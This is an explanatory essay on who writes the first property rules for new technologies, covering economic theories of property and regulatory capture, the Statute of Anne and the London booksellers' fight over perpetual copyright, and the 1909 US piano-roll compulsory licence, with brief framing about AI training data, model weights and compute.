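# Who writes the first rules when a technology creates a new kind of property

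## What it means to create property, and why the first rules matter

A property right is a claim to a resource that the state will enforce against other people. The law settled long ago who could hold such a claim to land, cattle or houses, and disputes today mostly concern the claim's limits. New technology reopens the question of who can hold a claim by making other resources valuable. Printing made the right to copy a text worth money, and broadcasting did the same for radio frequencies. Artificial intelligence has raised the value of the text and images that developers use to train their models. It has also raised the value of model weights, which are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves, and of compute, the specialised chips and data centres that carry out the calculations.

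Founding rules are the first statutes, court rulings or licence terms that determine who may own a new kind of asset and under what conditions. Legislators and judges often write these rules while the asset is still unfamiliar, and the people best placed to advise them tend to be incumbents, meaning parties already established in the trade. Many incumbents are intermediaries, such as publishers, broadcasters and cloud companies, which make their living between those who produce something and those who use it. How far such firms shape founding rules is a historical question, but the answer depends on how one defines property and undue influence.

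### A bundle of rights

Lawyers commonly describe property as a bundle of rights. The owner of a book may read it, lend it, sell it or refuse to lend it, but she may not print a thousand copies, because that right belongs to someone else. Law can divide these rights in unusual ways. The economist Harold Demsetz (1967), in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, quotes an account of early hunting customs near Quebec that let a starving person kill and eat another's beaver if he left the fur and tail. The owner kept his right to the part traders would buy, but could not deny the meat to someone starving.

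Contracts, trade secrets and licences can do some of what property rights do. Suppose a company has compiled a large collection of annotated maps. It can let a customer use them under a contract that forbids her to pass them on. If she breaks the contract, the company can sue her, but it generally has no claim against a stranger who ends up with the maps. A property right would give it a claim against the stranger too. If the company keeps the maps as a trade secret, the law punishes theft and breach of confidence, but a rival who surveys the same ground and draws the same maps does nothing wrong, and the protection ends once the secret is out. Under a government licence, a public authority permits something it would otherwise forbid, such as flying survey aircraft, usually for a fixed term and on conditions.

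In practice, property is not always distinct from other legal protections. Guggenberger, in *The Platform-Property Paradox* (2025), argues that terms of service, trade secrets and anti-hacking laws together work like property for Amazon, Google and Facebook, because they let each company shut others out of its network. On that view, the first rules can arise without any statute that mentions ownership, but the legal label still matters. *The Meaning of Property Rights* (2002), in *Land Economics*, warns economists that their analysis loses coherence when they ignore what lawyers mean by terms like "property". A broadcaster whose licence lapses, or a firm whose secret leaks, may have little left to enforce against the next user, even if its position had looked like ownership.

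### Consent, or a price

Once the law decides who holds a right, it must also decide how strongly to protect it. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes three kinds of protection. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it at a price the holder accepts, so the holder can refuse to sell. Under a liability rule, anyone may take the right by paying a price set by a court or other public body, even if the holder would have asked for more. The law may also make a right inalienable, which forbids its sale. The same asset can fall under different rules in different situations. A neighbour who wants a house must persuade its owner to sell, the government may take it at an official valuation, and the law will not let the owner sell it while drunk.

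Suppose a software firm would gain $100 from using the map collection, and the owner would accept anything above $60. Under a property rule, they might settle on $80 and gain $20 each. But if finding the owner and negotiating would cost $50, more than the $40 they would gain between them, no deal happens. Under a liability rule, the use can still go ahead at a price set by a tribunal. If the tribunal sets the price at $70 and the paperwork costs the firm $5, the firm gains $25 and the owner gains $10. If it sets the price at $40 instead, the firm gains $55 and the owner loses $20. The total gain is $35 either way, but the tribunal's price determines how it is divided.

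Truth on the Market's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, written for new law students, gives the usual advice to prefer property rules where deals are easy to make and outsiders would struggle to value the thing, and liability rules where deals are hard to make and the value is clearer. A compulsory licence is a liability rule that lets anyone use a protected work at a price set by law or a tribunal. It takes away the owner's veto and gives both sides a reason to lobby whoever sets the price.

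The first owner of a right matters even when the right can be sold. The economist Ronald Coase, who came to the problem through radio frequencies, showed that if bargaining cost nothing, resources would reach an efficient use whoever started with the right. Calabresi and Melamed accept this but show that the initial grant still affects how wealth is distributed. Suppose Taney likes noise and Marshall likes silence. If the law entitles Taney to make noise, Marshall has to pay for quiet, which makes Taney richer and Marshall poorer than under the opposite rule. Because what people will pay depends on what they have, even the amount of noise may differ. Bargaining also costs something in practice, and where trades are very expensive, Calabresi and Melamed observe, the initial grant has nearly the same effect as a ban on selling.

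### Three accounts of where property rights come from

Demsetz offered the best-known explanation of why property rights develop. He argued that they develop when the gains from getting people to account for externalities come to exceed the cost of doing so. An externality, in his usage, is a cost or benefit that people leave out of their decisions because bargaining over it would cost too much. New techniques and new markets usually trigger the change.

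His evidence came largely from the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock's work on the Montagnais, who lived around Quebec. Before the fur trade they hunted mainly for food. One family's success left fewer animals for the next, but the loss was too small to be worth preventing, and Leacock found no sign of private hunting land in Jesuit records from the 1630s and 1640s. The trade then raised the price of fur and the scale of hunting. By the early eighteenth century families were developing their own territories, and an account of 1723 describes hunters marking trees with their crests to keep others out. Nothing similar developed on the south-western plains, where the animals had little commercial value and wandered over such wide tracts that boundaries would have been harder to maintain and less useful.

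The comparison supports Demsetz on when and where property rights appeared, but it offers much less evidence about who got which territory, or who decided. Demsetz took no position on whether anyone had designed the change, and thought that in Western societies such adjustments came mostly through gradual shifts in custom and court precedent. The word "cost" is also imprecise. Guggenberger reads it as the expense of drawing and policing boundaries, and points out that if it covered every harm, including monopoly, the thesis would become that rights appear wherever they do more good than harm, which would be true by definition.

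The overhunting argument applies far more easily to compute than to training data or model weights. Two users can interfere with each other's use of a chip or a radio frequency, much as a beaver taken by one hunter is gone for the others, but a text that one person copies is still there for everybody else. *A Law and Political Economy of Intellectual Property*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, concludes that information goods therefore give no direct reason to exclude anyone. The remaining reason is the producer's need to recover the cost of making the goods, with an allowance for risk, and that need is limited. Some theorists reply that existing information also needs an owner to manage conflicting uses.

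Gary Libecap, an economist who studied American mines, rangeland, timber, fisheries and oilfields, argued in *Contracting for Property Rights* (1989) that nobody can explain the form of a property right without the details of the political negotiation behind it. The chapter *Analytical framework* explains that ownership assigns wealth and political power, so the parties fight over shares even when all of them would gain from having some rule.

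A later article, *Open-Access Losses and Delay in the Assignment of Property Rights* (2008), describes how disputes over new property rights unfold. Agreement is easier when the parties are few, expect similar gains and know roughly what those gains will be. When their expected gains differ, politicians have to arrange side payments from those who expect to gain most to those who expect to gain less, and they have reason to disguise them. These payments can make the rule less effective at its original purpose. Grandfathering, which gives existing users the new right automatically, is an obvious way to win over people who could otherwise block a deal. Delay is also common. An economist explained the waste in open fisheries in 1954, but New Zealand's system of fishing rights, one of the first, was not adopted until 1986. Rights to gold and silver were settled faster because the metals were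 valuable and claims were easy to mark out. Libecap adds that wasteful arrangements give some people an interest in defending them, which is a good reason to expect a first rule to outlast the circumstances that produced it.

The legal scholar Saul Levmore (2002), in *Two Stories about the Evolution of Property Rights*, doubts that we can usually tell which cases fit Demsetz's account and which fit Libecap's. For virtually every move towards private ownership or back to open access, Levmore finds both an optimistic story about saving the costs of bargaining and a suspicious one about interest groups. The examples range from highways and intellectual property to tennis courts. Both stories predict the same right at about the same time, so the right's existence doesn't show which one is correct. The right's details might, because a term much longer than producers need to recover their costs,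 or a clause that only one firm could use, is hard to reconcile with the optimistic story.

### Who turns up to bargain

In the 1960s, the economist Mancur Olson explained why some of the people affected by a rule are usually absent when it is negotiated. Lobbying is costly, and everyone in a group benefits from the result whether or not they paid for it. In an industry of five firms, each firm has a large stake and can see that its own contribution matters. Among millions of customers who each stand to lose a few dollars, almost nobody will lobby. According to ProMarket (2021), George Stigler of the University of Chicago concluded from Olson's work that compact groups of producers will organise more successfully than consumers.

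Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), claimed that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry". He asked why American oil refiners had obtained import quotas instead of cash. By his figures, the quotas cost consumers $5 billion or more a year, while $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry just as well. But a cash subsidy would have attracted new refiners to share it, and quotas avoided that. The case is relevant to property because an exclusive right also limits entry. Limited entry produces rent, income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use.

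Stigler's study of trucks comes closest to describing a founding rule, because it covers an old industry facing a new technology. Long-distance trucking grew in the 1920s as engines and roads improved, and by the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Stigler found that the limits were looser in states where farmers owned more trucks, where railway hauls were longer (so trucks competed less with trains), and where roads were better. Better roads are a public reason to allow heavier trucks, so we cannot tell from this pattern alone whether the limits reflect railway influence or sensible engineering. But Texas and Louisiana both allowed a 14,000-pound load on a truck serving one railway station and only 7,000 pounds on a truck serving two or more, a difference that road wear does not explain.

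Even Stigler did not expect the biggest firms to take everything, because politics gives small firms more weight than the market does. The smallest refiners, for example, received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil use, while the largest received 3.8 percent. Powerful outsiders also have a say. Later readers have narrowed the thesis further, and one assessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman points to drug-safety and banking rules that may do good on balance and still burden small firms far more than large ones, so an incumbent can gain from a rule that somebody else wanted for good reasons.

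### What would count as evidence of capture

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in Stigler's article, though readers now treat the two as nearly synonymous. Capture means that an industry, by its own effort, bends a rule or a regulator towards its own interest and away from the public's. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think scholars diagnose it far too readily, and ask for three pieces of evidence:

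1. an account of the public interest that someone could argue against and show to be wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Lobbying followed by a favourable law may satisfy none of these in full. Almost any rule benefits somebody, so a search for winners will usually find some. The law might have passed anyway, or the industry and the public might have wanted the same thing. Carpenter and Moss's best example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney predicted that the commission would come to share the railroads' view. Historians have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it records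 only one interested man's forecast, not what the commission later did.

New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the standard "exceptionally demanding" and notes that, by the editors' own admission, probably no case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may therefore miss some real capture. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring the public interest from the statutes a legislature has passed. That works for an agency that drifts from its mandate, but not for founding rules when the statute itself is under suspicion. For rights in information, cost recovery is a better yardstick, and critics can dispute it with figures. Earlier drafts of a bill, or the rule a similar country adopted, can help show what would have happened without the lobbying.

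Capture also comes in degrees. In *Conclusion*, Moss and Carpenter call capture weak if a regulation is still worth having after its costs and the loss from capture are subtracted from its benefits, and strong if it isn't. An incumbent might therefore distort a copyright law badly and still leave the public better off than with no copyright. Capture can mean less regulation as well as more. Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive when firms work to weaken or remove rules that serve the public, and a firm that depends on other people's material may gain most if that material never becomes anyone's property.

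### Five questions for any founding rule

These theories become testable when one asks what a particular rule gives to whom. Five questions cover most of it.

1. Who is the first owner? The law may choose the maker, the intermediary, the existing user, the highest bidder or nobody.
2. What does the right cover? A right to stop exact copies is much narrower than a right to stop anything derived from them.
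3. How long does it last? Some rights run for a fixed term. A licence may be renewable, and a trade secret lasts until it leaks.
4. What are the exceptions? They include free uses, such as those that the American doctrine of fair use permits after weighing four statutory factors, and compulsory licences, which allow use for a fee. An opt-out rule permits a use unless the rightholder has expressly reserved it, which leaves the trouble of objecting with the owner.
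5. Who administers the right? A court, a government agency and a society run by the rightholders will hear different people and keep different records. Under a liability rule, this is often also the body that sets the price.

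## The Statute of Anne and the London booksellers, 1695 to 1774

For most of the years from 1557 to 1695, the Stationers' Company, a London guild, decided who could own the right to print a book in England. Its members were printers, bookbinders and booksellers, and the booksellers did the work of modern publishers. The guild dated from 1403, but its power came from a charter that Queen Mary granted in 1557. The charter limited printing for sale to the Company's members and anyone with a separate grant from the Crown.

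A member who wanted to publish a book obtained a licence from the Company's wardens and entered the title in its register as his "copy". No other member could then print it. *Copyright, authors and censorship* (2010), a chapter in *The Cambridge History of the Book in Britain*, explains that a copy lasted for ever and that its owner could sell it, bequeath it or split it into shares. Only members could own a copy, which ruled out authors. Members took their disputes to the Company's own court, so the people who owned the rights also ran the register and the court.

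The charter's preamble complains of seditious and heretical books, and many historians have described a bargain in which the stationers policed the press in return for their monopoly. In *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*, the legal historian Ronan Deazley (2008) doubts that the arrangement began that way, pointing out that the guild had been asking for a charter since 1542. Elizabeth I, a Protestant, confirmed the charter in 1559 without removing its promise to defend Catholic doctrine, which would be odd if she thought of it mainly as a tool of censorship. Of about 1,600 titles that members entered between 1557 and 1571, only around fifty carried an official licence, nearly all from a bishop or archbishop.

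In 1641 Parliament abolished Star Chamber, the royal court whose decrees had backed the Company, and unauthorised presses multiplied. The Company responded with a petition, which Deazley discusses in *Commentary on the Humble Remonstrance of the Company of Stationers 1643* (2008). The petition made the bargain explicit. The Company offered to help suppress harmful books, which it claimed nobody could do as well as stationers, and asked for secure property in copies in return. Parliament agreed in June 1643. Every book now needed a licensor's approval and an entry in the Company's register, and nobody could print a registered work without its owner's consent. The Licensing Act of 1662 continued the arrangement.

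### What lapsed in 1695

In 1695 the House of Commons refused to renew the Licensing Act. Much of the case against it came from the philosopher John Locke, whose friend Edward Clarke sat in the Commons. *Commentary on Locke's Second Treatise on Government (1690)* (Deazley, 2008) sets Locke's objections beside those of the Commons. Locke's objections concerned the book trade more than free speech. He complained that the Stationers' Company monopolised the Latin classics, printed them badly and charged too much for them. He thought that someone who bought the right to print a work from a living author might reasonably keep it for perhaps 50 or 70 years, but that a perpetual right would harm learning.

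When the Act ended, censorship before publication ended too, and the register lost its legal backing. The Company kept its charter and hall, but its members could no longer stop others from printing their copies.

Clarke brought in a replacement bill that kept some licensing and left out property in books. The Master of the Stationers' Company called an emergency meeting within four days of the Commons allowing Clarke to prepare it. The Company petitioned that the bill would ruin its members and widows who lived on the income from copies. Clarke and his friend John Freke told Locke that the royal court, the bishops and the stationers all complained that the bill left out property, but meant different things by the word. The court wanted to go on granting printing patents, and the stationers wanted their register to settle ownership. Clarke and Freke guessed that the bishops had joined in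 because property was a popular word and "Licensor is not". The bill died in committee, and Deazley thinks the missing clause was the main reason.

So the stationers could help block a law that ignored them, but they could not get the old one back. Over the next ten years Parliament considered about a dozen press bills, including Clarke's, and passed only one, against blasphemy.

### Defoe and the new argument

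By then the government needed the Company's help less. Senior government officials had declared that they could still prosecute seditious writing under the ordinary law, and the political parties had found uses for an uncensored press. Daniel Defoe, who wrote propaganda for the politician Robert Harley, published *An Essay on the Regulation of the Press* in 1704, while the Commons was preparing the last licensing bill. Defoe warned that a licensor from one party would reject a book because its author belonged to the other (Deazley, *Commentary on Defoe's Essay on the Regulation of the Press 1704*, 2008). He proposed instead that every book name someone who would answer for it in court. He argued that the same law would give the named author an exclusive right to the work, which the author could assign to someone else.

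Defoe kept up the campaign in his periodical, the *Review*. In November 1705 he described an author who studies for seven years to finish a book, which a pirate immediately reprints and sells for a quarter of the price. A 1706 pamphlet, probably by John How, made a similar case for the trade. How was a printer whom the Commons had arrested in the affair that led to the 1704 bill. In February 1707 thirteen leading booksellers and printers told the Commons that piracy was discouraging learned men from writing. They said much the same in December 1709, and this time the Commons allowed a bill to be introduced.

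The literary historian Mark Rose, whom Deazley quotes, concluded that Defoe had given the booksellers "a new strategy for pursuing their own interests". Parts of that strategy were already in the 1643 petition, which warned that authors would stop writing if they lost the benefit of their copies and asked that a "production of the Brain" be treated in law like any other goods. After 1704 the booksellers kept that argument and dropped the offer to police the press. Defoe's version suited them because a right that an author could assign would usually end up with whoever bought the manuscript.

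### What the booksellers asked for and what they got

The bill reached the Commons on 11 January 1710 and became law on 5 April. Its original preamble described books as the "undoubted property" of their authors and of anyone who had bought them from an author. The final Act dropped that phrase, and its title gave the encouragement of learning as its purpose. Deazley's *Commentary on the Statute of Anne 1710* (2008) follows the amendments clause by clause.

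| | Bill as first presented | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the right | No limit | New books: 14 years, then 14 more to the author if still living. Books already in print: 21 years |
| Registration | At the Stationers' Company | The same, with a way round a clerk who refused |
| Complaints about high prices | Allowed | Allowed |
| Free copies for libraries | 3 | 9 |
| Free imports | Classics and books first printed abroad | Any foreign-language book printed abroad |
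| Time limit for suing | None | 3 months |

The Act also let anyone own the right to print a book. Its text, reproduced in Project Gutenberg's *The Statute of Anne* (2010), gives the right to authors and to any "other Person or Persons" who had bought it, so a bookseller no longer needed to belong to the guild. But the penalties for piracy applied only if the owner of a new book had entered its title in the Company's register, for a fee of sixpence. The Commons allowed the owner to place a notice in the official *Gazette* instead if the clerk refused to make the entry. However, they worded the clause badly, and read literally it gave the benefit of the notice to the clerk.

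A reader who thought a book too expensive could complain to the Archbishop of Canterbury, the Lord Chancellor or one of several other dignitaries, who could fix a lower price. A bookseller who then charged more faced a fine of £5 a copy. The clause was already in the bill before the Commons amended it, which suggests it was not Parliament's revenge on a greedy trade. In *The Statute of Anne* (Houston Law Review), Seville calls the system cumbersome and thinks the nine library copies had much more practical effect.

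The 14-year term probably came from the Statute of Monopolies of 1624, which governed patents. One pamphleteer had suggested ten years, and Locke had suggested 50 or 70, which the booksellers would have much preferred. The House of Lords added the author's second term. Deazley argues that the Lords did this so the right would return to the author, because they could have given longer protection by lengthening the first term, which would usually have benefited a bookseller.

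The right did not always return to the author after the first 14 years. Edward Young sold the first volume of his poem *Night Thoughts* to a bookseller in the 1740s, and was still alive when a printer named Robert Taylor reprinted it without permission. Taylor told the Court of Chancery that after 14 years only Young could object. In a 1765 decision that Deazley describes in *Commentary on Millar v. Taylor (1769)* (2008), the court let the booksellers enforce the right through both 14-year terms because they stood in the author's place.

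### Historians on the Act

John Feather, a historian of the book trade, thinks the Act served a few wealthy London firms by recognising their copies and giving them a remedy against pirates. On this view, even the vague drafting helped them, because the Act never defines "copy" or "property" and the leading booksellers knew which of their old practices they wanted the words to cover. L. Ray Patterson, a historian of copyright, called it a trade-regulation statute aimed at monopoly, in which authors had a minor part. Deazley replies that Parliament mainly wanted books produced for the public, and offered authors and booksellers a limited right in return. Rose, in a passage that Seville quotes, says the Act codified the Company's long-standing practices but added a time limit.

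The 21-year term is the best evidence for Feather's view. It applied to books already in print, so the Act's stated purpose of encouraging people to write does not explain it. It was a grandfather clause that gave the firms that had bought the rights to those books a monopoly on printing them until 1731.

Most of the other changes hurt the people who had asked for the law. They lost perpetual rights and their closed shop, and had to give away three times as many books. The wider import clause also mattered, since foreign-language works made up about a tenth of what London published in 1709. Deazley's reading fits the text better for new books, and Feather's fits better for old ones.

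Whether the Act amounts to capture depends partly on the starting point. It gave the booksellers a monopoly they lacked in the open trade of 1709, but one that would expire, unlike their monopoly under the guild's rules before 1695. Carpenter and Moss's test requires a shift away from the public interest. The Act can be seen as such a shift when compared with the trade of 1709, but as a shift toward the public interest when compared with the guild's rules.

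### The campaign to regain perpetuity

Protection for the old books ran out in April 1731. In 1735 the booksellers petitioned for a stronger Act, now promising Parliament more work for British paper-makers and printers and more revenue for the Crown. The resulting bill, which Deazley discusses in *Commentary on the Booksellers' Bill (1737)* (2008), offered 21 years for new books and seven more for old ones. An anonymous pamphleteer objected that any reason for a second term would equally justify a third, and so on until the monopoly was perpetual. One clause was also awkward for the booksellers because it let anyone publish a book whose owner had let it go out of print. Deazley treats this as a form of compulsory licence.

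The bill failed in the Lords, partly as an unintended result of a scheme by the poet Alexander Pope. Pope had tricked the bookseller Edmund Curll into publishing his private letters, so that he could justify bringing out his own edition. Curll's advertisement, which seemed to promise letters written by peers, appeared on the day the Lords were due to debate the bill. They summoned Curll, put off the debate and never returned to it.

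A second bill, in 1737, would have given authors a right for life and their heirs another eleven years, but it also cancelled any sale of the right after ten years, so booksellers would have had to keep buying back their own titles. This bill died in the Lords too, and Deazley suspects that the trade had stopped wanting it. The booksellers did obtain a ban on imported reprints in 1739, but they turned to the courts to seek a perpetual right.

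The booksellers' lawyers argued that authors had always owned their works at common law, the body of law that judges build up from case to case, and that the 1710 Act had merely added penalties. Such a right would never expire. The Act's wording left some room for this argument. It granted rights for fixed terms "and no longer", but it also provided that nothing in it would prejudice or confirm any right to print that a person might already claim. The booksellers could hold a perpetual right only if someone had owned one to sell them, so they needed the author to be an owner, as in the title of Rose's essay on these cases, *The Author as Proprietor*.

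The London booksellers also had serious competition by the middle of the century. In 1709 hardly anyone outside London printed books for the English market, so the trade had been united in lobbying Parliament. Now Scottish firms were reprinting English books once the statutory term ended, supplying shops in provincial England and exporting to America. By 1764 Alexander Donaldson of Edinburgh had opened a shop in London, near the Strand, where he advertised prices 30 to 50 per cent below the usual ones.

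The London bookseller Andrew Millar sued Donaldson unsuccessfully in Chancery. The Lord Chancellor lifted the temporary bans on Donaldson's editions and remarked that a perpetual right might be dangerous because its owner could suppress a book. According to Deazley, Millar then looked for a weaker opponent and found Taylor, the printer in the *Night Thoughts* case, who had also sold a thousand copies of James Thomson's poem *The Seasons*. Donaldson had printed them, but Millar kept Donaldson's name out of the case. Millar claimed £200 for a thousand unsold copies of his own edition, which implies a profit of four shillings on each.

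In 1769, the Court of King's Bench ruled three to one for perpetual copyright in *Millar v. Taylor*. Lord Mansfield, the Chief Justice, had argued the London booksellers' side as a barrister. He thought it just for an author to profit from his own work, and held that this principle did not depend on the Act. The dissenter, Joseph Yates, had argued the other side in an earlier case. Yates agreed that authors deserved a reward but saw no reason for it to last forever. He compared them with John Harrison, who had reportedly worked for twenty years on his timepiece and could have hoped for no more than a temporary patent.

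The victory did not extend to Scotland. When Hinton, who claimed the rights to a history of the Bible, sued Donaldson in Edinburgh, the Court of Session rejected the perpetual right in 1773 by eleven votes to one. One of the judges, Lord Kames, predicted that a perpetual monopoly would put good books beyond the reach of ordinary readers. Another, Lord Coalston, observed that the question hardly affected authors but mattered a great deal to booksellers, with those in London on one side and those in the rest of Britain on the other. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Hinton v. Donaldson (1773)*, doubts that either Mansfield's court or the Court of Session would have decided differently, given Mansfield's past and the value of the reprint trade to Scotland.

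### Donaldson v. Becket

Thomas Becket and his partners, who had bought Millar's rights in *The Seasons*, obtained a permanent ban on Donaldson's edition. Donaldson appealed to the House of Lords. As was usual in hard cases, the peers first asked the senior judges for advice, and eleven gave it. For two centuries most lawyers believed that ten of the judges had accepted a common-law right in principle, but that six of the eleven thought the 1710 Act had ended it. *Commentary on Donaldson v. Becket (1774)* (Deazley, 2008) finds that both figures are wrong, partly because the House misrecorded one judge's answer, and that seven judges believed in a common-law copyright, six of whom thought it had survived the Act.

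By the correct count, most of the judges sided with the London booksellers, but the booksellers still lost. Lord Camden, a former Lord Chancellor, had added two questions to the judges' list that required them to consider people who bought rights from authors as well as the authors themselves. After the judges gave their opinions, five peers spoke, four of them against the perpetual right. Camden told the House that a perpetual right would lock up the nation's learning in the hands of a few booksellers, who would charge whatever they liked. The peers voted to lift the ban. After February 1774, anyone in Britain could reprint a published book once its statutory term was over.

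Deazley credits the Lords with putting the reading public first, and the speeches support that. But the public also had an ally in Donaldson, who made his living from cheap reprints and could afford to fight the case to the end, whereas nobody like him had opposed the booksellers in 1710.

Six days after the ruling, the London booksellers went back to Parliament to ask for relief, saying they had honestly misunderstood the law. A bill to give them 14 more years on books already in print passed the Commons, despite petitions from Edinburgh, Glasgow, York and even other booksellers in London. The Edinburgh trade admitted that it lived mainly by reprinting English books and warned that the bill would ruin many families. The Lords let the bill lapse at the end of the session.

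Parliament did not object to perpetual copyright in itself. In 1775 the universities of Oxford and Cambridge asked for a permanent right in books that authors had given or bequeathed to them, and both Houses agreed in little over a month. Under the Act, the privilege would end if a university sold one of these copyrights, a condition that no bookseller could have met.

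## How American copyright came to be negotiated between industries

The first U.S. copyright statute, passed in 1790, gave authors of maps, charts and books a right with a first term of 14 years, as in the Statute of Anne. Congress added music in 1831, when people who wanted a new song at home bought the sheet music. By 1900 they could also buy it on a roll for a player piano. The roll is a strip of paper with holes that let air into a row of ducts, and the air entering each duct makes the piano sound a note. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), Americans had 70,000 to 75,000 of these pianos in 1902, and manufacturers made at least a million rolls that year. The composers John Philip Sousa and Victor Herbert complained to Congress that the manufacturers were using their work without paying them.

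### The piano-roll case

White-Smith, a music publisher, sued the Apollo Company for selling piano rolls of two of its songs, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe". The Supreme Court ruled for Apollo in February 1908. It defined a copy of a musical work as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". Most of the evidence suggested that even skilled roll makers could not read a roll as a pianist reads a score, so the justices treated it as part of a machine. They noted that American courts had taken this view since 1888, and that Congress had amended the copyright statute several times without changing the rule. If composers deserved payment for the rolls, Congress would have to change the law. Justice Holmes reluctantly agreed with the result. He thought that, in principle, anything that mechanically reproduced a tune should count as a copy unless there was a separate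 policy reason against it.

The Aeolian Company, a leading manufacturer of player pianos, was paying for White-Smith's case. Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018) describes contracts that Aeolian signed in 1902 with many of the major music publishers. In return for funding the lawsuit, Aeolian would get the right to make rolls of the publishers' songs if a court found that the publishers owned that right. Nathan Burkan, a lawyer who wrote a pamphlet for the company, put the cost so far at $50,000. The House Committee on Patents, in *The House Report on the Copyright Act of 1909* (1909), counted more than 80 publishers and found that the contracts also covered songs the publishers might acquire later. A second set of contracts dealt with the possibility that Congress would create the right instead.

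A company that made piano rolls would normally want music to be free, but Aeolian was spending money to create a right that it would then have to pay for. Its rivals thought it was doing this because, if the contracts held, nobody else could buy the same songs at any price. Aeolian's motives may have been more mixed, since a company that later became part of it had paid a songwriter as early as 1882, when no court required it. Burkan argued that the contracts left out some popular music and did not cover phonograph records at all. Even so, Mostly IP History reads the pamphlet as close to an admission that Aeolian would have dominated the player-piano market.

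### A right with a fixed price

A bill introduced in 1906 would have given copyright owners exclusive control over any device that reproduced their music to the ear. The House committee at first favoured this full right, but the hearings made it fear a "mechanical-music trust", in which one company would buy up the popular songs and take over the trade in machines too. John O'Connell, who represented several New York player-piano makers, said his clients would accept paying composers if any manufacturer that paid could use the music.

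Congress considered several ways to set the royalty, according to Harry Henn's study in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960). One bill of May 1908 would have let rivals pay the lowest royalty that any licensee had agreed to. Another would have set it at two cents for a phonograph record and a tenth of the retail price for anything else, and a third, in January 1909, at 5 percent of the manufacturer's receipts. Congress settled on two cents for every roll or record, which was about 5 percent of the manufacturer's price at the time.

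The U.S. Congress' *1909 Copyright Act* (1909) let a composer or publisher refuse to allow any mechanical copies of a song. But once the owner had made or permitted one, "any other person" could make similar use of the song for two cents a copy. A song that sold 25,000 rolls, as each of Aeolian's bestsellers had, would earn its owner $500, whichever companies made them. Companies could still make mechanical copies of songs published before July 1909 without paying.

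Aeolian therefore got the right it had gone to court for, but its exclusive contracts became useless, because a publisher that let Aeolian record a new song had to let everyone else record it too. In *Æolian Co. v. Royal Music Roll Co.* (1912), Aeolian asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York to stop a rival from duplicating Aeolian's perforated rolls. According to a commentary in the archives of Mechanical Music Digest, the judge granted this narrower protection, although Aeolian could no longer hold an exclusive licence to the music itself.

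Aeolian's rivals kept access to new songs but now had to pay for them. Composers gained an income they had no legal claim to before, but after the first recording they could neither refuse a manufacturer nor charge it more than two cents. Congress had replaced what Calabresi and Melamed call a property rule with a liability rule, as some people now propose for AI training. Composers still did well by the standards of the time, and the House committee believed that no legislature had yet gone so far for them. Austria let manufacturers use music freely, Britain had excluded piano rolls from its 1906 law on pirated copies, and Germany restricted only machines that imitated a live performer's expression.

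The licence is therefore hard to describe as capture by either side. Aeolian had tried to shape the rule, but failed largely because its competitors could afford lawyers and came to the hearings to oppose it, much as Donaldson had fought the London booksellers. The main flaw appeared later, because Congress left the price at two cents until the 1976 Act, by which time consumer prices had risen about sixfold.

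### Writing the law by conference

In *Copyright Legislation and Technological Change* (1989), the legal scholar Jessica Litman traces the 1909 Act to private meetings. The Senate's patent committee did not want an expert commission to revise copyright, and thought it improper for Congress to authorise a conference of interested parties, but it told the Librarian of Congress that it would be delighted if he called one himself. In 1905 he invited authors, publishers, photographers, libraries, printers' unions and others who already benefited from copyright law. He did not invite the makers of piano rolls, phonographs or films, although one man from the phonograph industry heard about the meetings and came anyway. The conferences produced the 1906 bill, which included an exclusive right over mechanical music.

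The companies left out were furious, and some told Congress it had fallen for a monopolists' conspiracy. By 1908 there were four rival bills. At the end of that year's hearings, a songwriters' representative suggested that songwriters, publishers and manufacturers meet to settle the matter. Representative Currier, who chaired the House committee, assured them that Congress would pass a bill they agreed on, and it did so in March 1909.

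Litman finds that the groups missing from later talks also did badly in the results. In the 1920s composers and publishers helped to write a bill that gave them new rights at the expense of radio broadcasters, who had no representative in the talks. The 1909 Act was drafted before broadcasting existed and suited it poorly. Most courts held that a station owed royalties for the music it played, even if listeners paid nothing, but the station could not copyright its own programmes.

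At least one future industry was luckier, because the 1909 Act exempted music played on coin-operated machines. The theory was that songs heard in penny arcades helped sell sheet music. Phonograph manufacturers later used the exemption to launch the jukebox, which they sold to establishments that wanted music without paying royalties.

### Broad rights and narrow exceptions

The next complete revision took 21 years, and *A Brief History of Copyright Revision* (Cooper, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "saga". It began as an attempt to avoid the conferences. Arthur Fisher, the Register of Copyrights, planned to take three years, with experts advising and his own staff at the Copyright Office deciding policy. The office's 1961 report, published shortly after his death, proposed fairly modest changes. Copyright lawyers disliked it so much that several said they would rather keep the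 old law. Fisher's successor, Abraham Kaminstein, offered to drop the unpopular proposals and asked the industries to negotiate. They spent about five years producing a bill and another eleven settling their remaining disputes in Congress.

In Litman's account of these talks, copyright owners wanted rights broad enough to cover uses that nobody had invented yet. Users in the room were willing to agree if the bill exempted their own uses. Owners then pressed to make each exception as narrow as possible. Schools, for instance, began by asking for a broad educational exemption and ended by asking for limited photocopying. The broad rights applied to everyone without an exception, including industries that did not yet exist.

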